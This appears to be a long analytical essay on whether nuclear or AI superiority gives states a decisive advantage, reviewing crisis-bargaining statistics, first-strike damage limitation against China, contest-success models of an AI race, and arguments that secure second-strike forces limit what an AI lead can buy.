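A simple version of the reasoning goes as follows. Backing down is worth zero. Standing firm wins a stake worth $V$, unless war breaks out, with probability $p$, and costs the government $C$. Standing firm is the better choice as long as

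$$(1-p)V - pC > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{V}{V+C}.$$

If the government values the stake at $V = 1$ and its losses would be $C = 100$, it will accept a risk of just under 1 per cent. If superior forces would halve its losses to 50, it will accept just under 2 per cent, the same risk it would accept if its losses stayed at 100 but it cared twice as much about the stake. Jervis treated resolve as an alternative to superiority in explaining who wins, but in this model superiority increases resolve.

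But halving the losses is very hard. On McNamara's figures, 1,600 delivered American warheads would have killed 118 million Soviet citizens. To halve that number, the Soviet Union would have had to stop about five in six of the warheads. A modest lead in warheads would have changed the death toll very little.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested the theory on crises between nuclear-armed states. He ran a regression on 52 observations, each recording whether one state won its crisis against another, to estimate how a larger arsenal affected the probability of victory. After controlling for conventional military strength and other factors, he found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win. He also found some support for the idea that the political stakes matter.

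*Survivability not Superiority*, a draft replication by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), found this result fragile. The 52 observations are really 26 pairs of opponents, each counted once from either side, so one state's win already implies the other's failure. Kroenig had tried to allow for this, but an error in the data grouped the observations into 17 clusters instead of 26. Correcting the error and applying a standard adjustment for small samples raised the p-value (the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if superiority had no effect) from 0.003 to 0.039. A better adjustment raised it to 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

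A p-value of 0.072 is hardly proof that superiority does nothing. The dependence on individual cases is more damaging. The result lost significance when Higgins and colleagues dropped Britain and France, which were American allies and not independent contestants. They also questioned several of the cases:

- France appears in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 with an arsenal of zero.
- Israel appears as a nuclear power in the Six Day War of 1967, although the CIA's director had told the National Security Council that May that there were no nuclear weapons in the area.
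- The United States appears as a contestant with the Soviet Union over the Congo, where it had only helped Belgium with a rescue mission.
- Published estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals overlap so much that it is unclear which country was superior in 1999 and 2001.

Higgins and colleagues found that an assured second strike predicted victory more reliably than a larger arsenal. That would support Jervis and Waltz, but Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so small a dataset, and the warning applies to their own finding too.

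Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied compellent threats, which demand that a state give something up or change what it is doing, whereas deterrent threats aim to stop it from acting. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) covers more than 200 compellent threats backed by military force between 1918 and 2001, and finds that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them as punishment would do the user too much harm for the threat to be believable. In the book that followed, nuclear states got their way 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. Even a nuclear monopoly over the target gave no statistical advantage.

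The raw percentages may mislead, because nuclear states may make harder demands or challenge tougher opponents, though Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistical tests try to allow for this. The two studies can also both be right. Kroenig compares larger and smaller arsenals in crises between nuclear powers and counts a successful defence as a win, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly ask whether having the bomb at all helps a state extract concessions. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), such results can change with the choice of cases and methods because nuclear crises don't all work the same way.

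The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of nuclear superiority. The United States had seven or eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. But the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, and it was trying to stop a new deployment close to its own coast. In 1982 six of Kennedy's advisers, including McNamara, wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor, though several of them had an interest in saying so because they had built their reputations on that view. Kroenig's theory and Jervis's both predict the American success, so the crisis doesn't help us decide between them.

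Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, raise another problem for both sides of the argument. A government that expects to lose a crisis will often avoid it or settle early. The remaining crises are between well-matched opponents, so their outcomes are hard to predict from anything visible beforehand. Superiority might have mattered most in disputes that never became crises, and neither dataset would show that effect.

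The statistical evidence therefore supports only a weak conclusion. A larger arsenal may give a state some advantage, but 26 pairs of opponents are too few to measure it, and the evidence that nuclear weapons help a state extract concessions is poor.

### How much damage could a first strike prevent?

Glaser and Fetter chose a case in which superiority was more likely to be useful than it ever was against the Soviet Union. In 2016 China had only about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, 20 in silos and 25 on large trucks. Glaser and Fetter asked whether the United States could destroy enough of these missiles to significantly reduce its losses in a nuclear war.

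They set a range for what would count. At the upper end, the United States would keep the damage below what 40 megatons would do to its cities, which is to kill about a fifth of the population. At the lower end, it would keep the damage below that of ten warheads on ten cities. Even ten warheads would be ruinous, since hitting the centres of the ten largest cities would end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of national income.

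The silos were the easier targets. Glaser and Fetter estimated that the United States had a 55 to 95 per cent chance of destroying all 20 with ten Trident IIs or 40 Minuteman IIIs. If it could detect when its own missiles failed and quickly launch replacements, the chance rose to at least 90 per cent.

Missiles on trucks were much harder to destroy because the trucks were hard to find. Once American sensors had found a truck, one warhead would be enough if it stayed still for half an hour, and a few to a dozen could probably destroy it if it was moving along a highway. During the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties over six weeks in search of Iraq's 30 or so mobile Scud launchers, without a confirmed kill. Iraq fired 88 Scuds during that time.

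China's launchers might be easier to find, because they are much larger and travel with support vehicles, and a nuclear weapon does not need such an exact location. But China is vast and has strong air defences. Radar satellites able to monitor the launchers day and night would cost at least $100 billion. Small camera satellites would be far cheaper, but they cannot see through cloud or at night, and China could counter them with tunnels and decoys.

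If all 25 mobile missiles survived and 80 per cent of them worked, China could launch 20. If the United States fired two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor had a 30 per cent chance of a hit, about half of the warheads, or ten, would get through ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). With decoys and attacks on the American radars, China could get most of the 20 through. In 2016 the United States could still meet the upper limit but not the lower one, and Glaser and Fetter expected it to come close to being unable to meet even the upper limit as China's mobile force approached 100.

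All this assumes that China would send out its mobile missiles early in a crisis, with their warheads on, and could still give orders to fire after an American attack on its leaders and communications. RAND estimated that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would survive an American strike in 2017 if China's forces were on low alert, and 41 to 72 if on high alert. Glaser and Fetter conclude that the outcome of the competition "will be determined by China."

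That partly supports Lieber and Press's argument, since China has to keep responding to American efforts. But if tunnels and decoys are cheaper than the satellites used to search for them, China can preserve a small retaliatory force without matching the American arsenal. The sufficiency point then depends somewhat on the rival's technology and much less on the size of its force.

Green and Long replied in 2017 that damage limitation is far more plausible in a long arms race than Glaser and Fetter allow, and that it can make a vital contribution to American strategy. The record of Cold War tracking partly supports them, because few outsiders knew at the time how well it was going. But China has since been building a much larger force. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected it to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700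 within a few years, and reported a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

Glaser and Fetter also question how much success would be worth. In the late 1960s a secretary of defense told President Johnson that the Soviets would "lose their deterrent" if the United States could cut its own deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter doubt this, because they cannot think of anything a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million. Saving 80 million or more lives would be an enormous benefit if war came anyway, but it would not make starting a war attractive.

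Their point also answers Kissinger's worry about allies. A smaller expected loss makes a threat to fight for an ally somewhat more believable, as the brinkmanship formula suggests, but the threat remains hard to believe as long as the expected loss far exceeds the stake. Glaser and Fetter would rely on American and allied conventional forces to protect Japan and other allies in East Asia. They also warn that a damage-limiting force would make crises more dangerous, since each side would have a reason to fire before it lost the chance.

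### Golden Dome and American targets

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, soon renamed Golden Dome, against attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones. Earlier administrations had told Russia and China that American defences were not directed at them. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system designed to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea.

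Interceptors in space could hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. But they orbit the earth, so at any moment most of them are too far away to help. Suppose one in 50 is within reach of a launch site. Stopping ten missiles launched together would then take 500 interceptors, even if every interceptor worked, and each missile the attacker added would require 50 more. McNamara faced the same kind of problem with missile defence in the 1960s.

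Such a shield would be more useful after an American first strike, when it would face only the missiles that had survived. A system that could stop 20 missiles would do little against several hundred, but it might stop most of 25 survivors. Russian and Chinese planners therefore have reason to judge Golden Dome together with American counterforce weapons, and to build more missiles even if they doubt the shield will work well.

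American targeting policy gives some support to the view that nuclear superiority never lost its value. President Obama's 2013 guidance required the military to keep significant counterforce capabilities and explicitly rejected minimum deterrence, which means keeping only the weapons needed for a credible threat of retaliation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so no treaty now stops the United States from adding warheads.

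Some in Washington want the United States to target Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. War on the Rocks' *Two Myths about Counterforce* quotes Franklin Miller, a former senior official, calling for the United States to threaten the key assets of both countries "separately and in combination," including their military forces. The article argues that the United States should stop targeting their nuclear forces, because enough of them will survive an attack that it would not meaningfully limit the damage to the United States. The choice affects how many warheads the United States needs. China has built about 320 new missile silos since 2020, and aiming two warheads at each would add 640 to the American requirement.

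## The case that AI advantages are relative and reward continued racing

North Korea's nuclear arsenal is small and crude, but it can still deter much stronger countries. Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London (not Keith Payne, the critic of minimum deterrence), doubted that second-rate AI would be nearly as useful. Payne (2018) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that "marginal quality might prove totally decisive". Other things being equal, he expected the better AI to defeat the inferior one comprehensively.

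Payne reasoned that small advantages in speed and accuracy can add up to dominance in a fight. If two aircraft fly themselves and one reacts slightly sooner, it may win nearly every time. By the time he wrote, an AI system had outperformed an experienced military pilot in simulated air combat. But software beating a person is weak evidence that a small difference between two programs would decide a war. Payne himself hedged with "might", and he expected the first military AI to be specialised and tactical.

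He also expected that before a war, governments would be unsure whose AI was better. Each might then think it could win, and in a crisis take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Other writers expect much more from AI than victory in battle. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. A state with such a lead could prevail over even nuclear-armed rivals.

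The value of a head start depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If AI capability doubles every five years, that country's systems are about 7 per cent more capable than its rival's. If capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. People who expect a decisive advantage therefore tend to expect very fast progress, perhaps with AI doing much of the research.

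Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China. He wrote that countries that have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this line as the central assumption of the case for racing. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

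A month later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump was blunter, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

Bostrom's idea and Payne's imply different kinds of race. If the first country to build superintelligence can dominate everyone else, the race ends when one country builds it. If the better algorithm wins only the next battle, a country has to stay ahead for as long as it has a rival.

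### A formula for relative advantage

Economists have a standard formula for contests in which only the comparison matters. If two countries have AI capabilities $A$ and $B$, the chance that the first one wins is

$$p = \frac{A^m}{A^m + B^m}.$$

The exponent $m$ determines how much a lead improves a country's chance of winning. Hirshleifer (2000) called it the decisiveness parameter in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* and applied this kind of analysis to lawsuits and strikes as well as combat. The table shows the leading country's chance of winning.

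| $m$ | 5% lead | 10% lead | Twice the rival's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 52% | 55% | 80% |
| 10 | 62% | 72% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If both countries double their capability, a factor of $2^m$ cancels and the chances stay the same. However much one country builds, the other can reduce the first country's chances by building more, so the formula has no sufficiency point. It would describe nuclear deterrence poorly, because it gives a country with a hundredth of its rival's capability about a 1 per cent chance of winning at $m = 1$ and almost none at $m = 10$, yet a country that can be sure of landing ten warheads may deter a rival that has a thousand.

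In these terms, Payne claims that $m$ is large for military AI. The formula also shows why his point about uncertainty matters. Suppose a government knows only that its AI is between 10 per cent worse and 10 per cent better than its rival's. The uncertainty hardly matters at $m = 1$, where the government's chance of winning is between 47 and 52 per cent, but at $m = 10$ the chance is between 26 and 72 per cent.

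Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya found that economists can derive this formula in several ways, for example from axioms or from assumptions about chance. None of these derivations gives a value of $m$ for AI. Ewerhart points out that the formula also fits accounts of combat poorly. According to those accounts, extra troops should bring increasing returns while a side is outnumbered and decreasing returns once it outnumbers the enemy. Hirshleifer had proposed an alternative with this property, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference $A - B$ instead of the ratio.

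If the odds depend instead on the difference between the two sides' capabilities, doubling both helps the leader. A country with 11 units against 10 leads by one, and after both double it leads by two, so its chances improve. If AI works like this, a steady 10 per cent lead becomes more valuable as both countries advance. But equal rivals still have even odds at every level, so this version has no sufficiency point either.

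### How much a race can cost

It is tempting to conclude that two countries in such a contest will keep building until one of them is exhausted. But money spent on AI is money they can't spend on anything else, and at some point a slightly better chance of winning is not worth the price. Suppose each unit of capability costs one unit of money, and both countries value winning at $V$. Each chooses its spending to make $pV$ minus that spending as large as possible. When both are doing this and have spent equal amounts,

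$$\frac{mV}{4A} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = B = \frac{mV}{4}.$$

At $m = 1$ each country spends a quarter of the value of the prize. At $m = 2$ each spends half, so together they spend all of it.

This solution only works up to $m = 2$. At $m = 10$, it would have each country spend two and a half times the value of the prize for an even chance of winning it, and either would do better by giving up. Instead, each does best by unpredictably spending heavily at some times and very little at others. A lemma in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that when $m$ is 2 or more, two rivals gain nothing on average, so their combined spending averages the full value of the prize. Raising $m$ from 2 to 10 makes a small lead far more important but doesn't raise that average.

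Competition in AI may be more like a series of contests, with a new one for each generation of systems. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that expected total spending stays below the value of the prize if the series can end after a finite number of battles, as a best-of-five match can end after three. The upper limit on spending gets closer to the value of the prize as the minimum number of battles increases.

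Even if no level of capability is enough, a country will spend no more on a race than it thinks the prize is worth. That limit may be very high, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake may value the prize at nearly everything it has. The point where the countries stop is also not a point of sufficiency, because if chips become cheaper or the prize looks bigger, both will build more and neither will be safer.

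The two countries could also have had the same odds for less money. With $V = 100$ and $m = 1$, each spends 25 and wins half the time, for an average net gain of 25. If both cut their spending to 12.5, the odds stay even and the net gain rises to 37.5. But then either country could raise its spending to about 23 and expect a net gain of 42.

### The suicide region

The contest formula leaves out the possibility that the technology itself causes a catastrophe. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes that possibility in a model of two countries racing to deploy AGI. Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear first strike, for which the break-even prize is $V^* = (I + (1-\pi)D)/\pi$.

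For AGI the letters change their meaning a little. $V$ is the value of AGI to the country that deploys it first, and $I$ is the cost of deployment. $\pi$ is now the chance that the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. If it isn't, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them $D$. In the simplest version the loser gets no share of the prize, so the expected payoffs to the leader and the follower are

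$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = -(1-\pi)D.$$

The catastrophe term appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a country compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Deploying first is then better whenever $V$ is greater than $I/\pi$.

With $I = 1$, $D = 100$ and a 90 per cent chance of alignment, a country would rather deploy first than second if the prize is worth more than about 1.1. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 12. Between those two figures, each country will rush to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If the catastrophe becomes twice as bad, the upper figure rises to about 23 and the lower one stays at 1.1, so a greater danger makes the region wider. (Tan's formal statement subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the result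 is correct.)

The figures of 12 and 23 are the same as those for a nuclear first strike with a 90 per cent chance of success, because the formula is the same for both gambles. But a country that holds back from a nuclear strike expects the peace to continue, which the model counts as zero. If it holds back from deploying AGI, it expects its rival to go ahead, so in this example it expects to lose 10.

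Tan's own proposal for legal liability shows how much depends on assuming that the loser can't retaliate. He considers making developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. Because this cost falls only on the leader, it doesn't cancel, and it raises the threshold for deploying first.

A surviving nuclear arsenal could have a similar effect. Suppose that if the winner tried to use its AGI to dominate the loser, there would be a probability $\rho$ of retaliation costing the winner $R$. A small extension of Tan's model then gives

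$$V = \frac{I}{\pi} + \rho R$$

as the prize at which a country would deploy first. If retaliation would cost 100, even a 10 per cent chance of it raises the threshold from about 1.1 to about 11. The upper threshold rises by the same amount, so a suicide region still exists, but it starts at a much larger prize. Whether any arsenal would survive a superintelligent opponent is a separate question.

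Tan also assumes that the rival will deploy if given the chance. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two countries decide before the race starts whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

If the rival really will go ahead, a country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of alignment at 90 per cent and its rival's at 80. With $D = 100$, deploying first reduces its expected losses from a catastrophe by 10, ten times the cost of deployment, so in this model it would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing.

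### If superintelligence is decisive, is racing wise?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that racing defeats its own purpose under those assumptions.

If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would soon make their nuclear deterrent useless, they would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, or to steal the results. Securing the project well would make an attack more likely, but securing it poorly would let China catch up. The United States could avoid this dilemma if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be little reason to race China. The United States could also try to hide the project, but very large data centres would be difficult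 to hide. China might also hold off attacking because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave much time for safety.

Even a successful project would be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could overpower every other military only if it improved extremely quickly, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of such a system could also overpower their own government. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to protect.

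Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to print this last pair in reverse, but the text requires this reading.) If $q$ is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

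$$10q > 2q + (1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{1}{9}.$$

A government would need to be only about 11 per cent confident of its rival's restraint, so even very imperfect monitoring might be enough.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. In the game, being at the rival's mercy is only one point worse than a race between the two. A government that put being at its rival's mercy at −100 would need to be 93 per cent confident that the rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it also valued winning alone at more than 10, it would do better to race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman answer that war, loss of control or tyranny at home would leave even the winner badly off. They may well be right, but someone who thinks those risks are small will not find the game persuasive.

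Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are less sure how superintelligence would affect relations between states, but they take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously. They argue against racing for it because the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. Past arms races carried the first two risks, but no earlier weapon could escape its owner's control and pursue its own goals.

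Rendall and colleagues also dispute Aschenbrenner's claim that racing can make AI safer. He argued that with a "healthy lead," the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work if necessary, and then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. They object that China would first have to let the United States build superintelligence without attacking. Washington would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

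The contest formula suggests another problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. If a country lets a 10 per cent lead shrink to 5 per cent, its chance of winning falls by about one percentage point at $m = 1$ and ten points at $m = 10$. The more decisive a small lead is, the more a country risks by giving part of it up. A country with twice its rival's capability could slow down without much reducing its chance of winning, so the plan needs a very large lead.

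Rendall and colleagues would rather have the United States share its safety research, even without an agreement, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

They also doubt that China is now racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public behaviour. American policy has been inconsistent too, since the government has loosened export controls on advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. If China does care less about winning, the United States has less reason to spend. Suppose $m = 1$ and the prize is worth 100 to the United States but only 25 to China. The United States then does best to spend 16 and China 4, which gives the United States an 80 per cent chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues fear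 that American talk of a race will persuade China to join one. If China also came to value the prize at 100, the United States would spend 25 and win only half the time.

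## The case that nuclear deterrence limits what an AI lead can buy

If an American superintelligence disabled all but a few dozen of China's nuclear missiles, China could still destroy the largest American cities. This is the main objection to the claim that whoever wins an AI race will dominate everyone else. On this view, a secure second strike is sufficient to avoid conquest, even for a country whose AI is worse than its rival's, because retaliation would do the attacker far more harm than conquest is worth.

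James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He uses "AGI" broadly, for everything from current machine learning to superintelligence. He doubts that any of it would help a country take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state.

### From wrestling match to auction

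Fearon compares a major war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger wrestler can throw the other even if he cares less about winning. A war between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. A country that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding because it can still strike the other side's cities.

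The brinkmanship formula, in which a government accepts a risk of war of up to $V/(V+C)$, shows how little an AI lead might be worth in such an auction. Suppose that each side would lose $C = 100$ in a nuclear war. An attacker that values the territory it wants at $V = 5$ will accept a risk of about 5 per cent. A defender that values its survival at $V = 50$ will accept 33 per cent, so it can outbid the attacker. The attacker's better drones make no difference unless they reduce its own losses in a nuclear war. Halving those losses would raise the attacker's limit only to 9 per cent. To match the defender, the attacker would have to reduce them from 100 to 10.

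Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's. He thinks such a country would once have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. But North Korea had already survived for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, with a Chinese alliance and artillery in range of Seoul. Russia may be a better example. NATO's members are much richer than Russia and have armed Ukraine since 2022, but they have not sent their own forces to fight, partly because they fear nuclear war.

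Fearon concludes that AI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by enabling a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. He allows that an AI able to brainwash a country's leaders would also undo those effects, but isn't sure that nuclear weapons would then be "even a top-five problem."

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers at about the same time. Fearon expects this to involve thousands of uncertain steps. The attacker could test its missiles and software separately, but it could never test the whole strike. It takes about 300 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a procedure fails less than 1 per cent of the time. An air traffic control system is also complicated, but engineers can find its faults because it runs every day.

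Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts he would simply believe it. She and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed this in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast.

A president's doubts about an AI system could matter more than its accuracy. The table gives the break-even prize for a disarming strike when, as in the earlier examples, the attacker loses 1 by attempting the strike and 100 if the rival retaliates. The figures include a chance that the rival has completely fooled the AI system, in which case the strike fails.

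| Chance of success reported by the system | Break-even prize if the president trusts it fully | If he sees a 5% chance that it has been fooled | If he sees a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 6.4 | 12 |

A president who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of deception needs a prize of 12 even when the system reports 99.9 per cent. A president who fully trusted the system would need about the same prize if it reported 90 per cent. Improving the system further would hardly lower the required prize, so the rival gains a lot from maintaining that doubt.

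### Submarines, trucks and command posts

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. In the best case for the attacker, AI would combine faint clues such as sonar echoes, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the slight surface wake that radar satellites might detect. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

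Winter-Levy thinks this would be extremely difficult. Most underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. The rival could sabotage sensors near its coast, jam them, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic for the attacker. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

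Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software is good at finding patterns in large collections of images. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train the software on.

The attacker also has to strike before the truck has moved far. If a truck can drive at 50 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the truck may be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres (less if it has to stay on roads). If AI and faster weapons cut the delay to ten minutes, the area falls to about 220 square kilometres. But doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area, which is why Winter-Levy mentions faster trucks as a cheap countermeasure.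 Lalwani adds that the owner can hang netting over roads, build decoys, or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites to create gaps in the attacker's coverage.

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Lalwani says the American command system has more than 150 parts, and some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the greatest uncertainty, because AI might find a way into these networks. But the attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. Britain's missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to fire and which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Still, a delay of a few hours would give the attacker more time to hunt for the remaining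 weapons.

The other possibility is a nearly perfect missile defence. Fearon expects rivals to get around it with hypersonic missiles, decoys or weapons that do not fly. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defence. Fearon also suggests that a country could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities, since traffickers smuggle huge quantities of drugs. Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in 2025 with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia.

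But smuggled bombs would be a poor substitute for missile submarines. They can deter a rival only if it believes they exist, and it will then search for them. Their owner would also struggle to control them in a foreign city. As a last resort they weaken the case for perfect defence, but a government that depended on them would hardly feel secure.

### Deception and the limits of data

RAND researcher Edward Geist gives a more general reason to doubt that AI will expose nuclear forces. In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that more sensors will not solve the problem of finding them. Lin (2025), in a review with the same title, says Geist has two reasons for this view.

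The data may be wrong because sensors break and enemies plant false information, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore. More data of the same doubtful quality can't provide that theory.

Geist's other reason comes from computer science. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is called sensor fusion, and the number of possible pictures can grow extremely fast. If two satellites photograph the same 20 trucks at different times, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in one photograph to those in the other. Algorithms can still find the best match quickly, but no known algorithm can always do so for three or more sets of observations.

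Lin points out that this argument applies to the worst case, and that the situations commanders actually meet may be much easier. Lin also notes that an approximate answer may take far less computing than the best one. Winter-Levy doesn't go as far as Geist either. An attacker that has to destroy nearly every missile may not be able to rely on an approximate answer, but computational theory alone doesn't show that the problem is hopeless.

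The argument from deception is stronger because the defender can make the problem harder on purpose. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and 400 decoys. An attacker who can't tell them apart needs 1,000 warheads to aim two at each. An AI system that recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes only 5 per cent of the decoys for launchers would reduce the targets to 115 and the warheads to 230, but the attack would leave five launchers untouched.

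Geist thinks AI may help the hider more than the finder. An essay in War on the Rocks describes "fog of war machines", automated planners that choose deceptions to make an enemy's data useless. Software can learn to recognise fakes by comparing them with genuine examples, so a clever hider would also put signs of fakery into its genuine radio traffic. Lin notes that the defender knows its own forces better than the attacker does, and can test its tricks against them.

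### What if AI makes weapons cheap?

All these countermeasures take time and money, and a large AI lead might leave a rival short of both. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes are physically possible but have so far been too expensive. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leader could then launch many radar satellites to look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers, deploy large numbers of underwater drones, and put tens of thousands of missile interceptors in space. If missiles became more accurate, small warheads might also be enough to destroy silos. Pimpale thinks such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it more tempting.

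His case depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of the interceptor needed to stop it from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile.

Even the tenfold forecast is doubtful. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on making and operating their products and the rest on research and overheads. If AI made the research and overheads free, total costs would fall only to a half or a third of their current level. A tenfold fall would require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent as well. Pimpale has some evidence that this is possible. A star tracker, which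 a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

Space-based interceptors would have to be numerous, even if they were cheap. A forum essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, says the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to be sure of stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18. At Pimpale's lower price of $100,000 each, that comes to $160 million for one missile. If only 20 missiles survived a first strike and the enemy launched them together, by the same arithmetic 32,000 interceptors might stop them. Those would cost $3.2 billion at the lower price, or $32 billion at $1 million each, before the cost of putting them in orbit. The United States could afford either, so cheap interceptors would matter most after a first strike.

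The forum essay also doubts that a first strike could work by itself. It argues that nuclear weapons give a country time, which is only useful if the country can improve its forces before the leader overcomes them. China has its own AI industry and could probably keep up. Russia has large nuclear forces but can hardly compete in AI, so it might become too poor to protect its position. Smaller nuclear powers would be even more vulnerable.

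The most important disagreement here is about speed. Winter-Levy says to compare how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast the threatened country adapts. Many countermeasures, such as netting and decoys, do not require advanced AI. The leader would need years to build factories and satellites, and its rivals would see them. The harder case is software that suddenly extracts much more information from data the leader already collects, because the rival might not notice until too late. Even then, the software could find only what the sensors had recorded, and the leader would still have to trust it enough to start a nuclear war.

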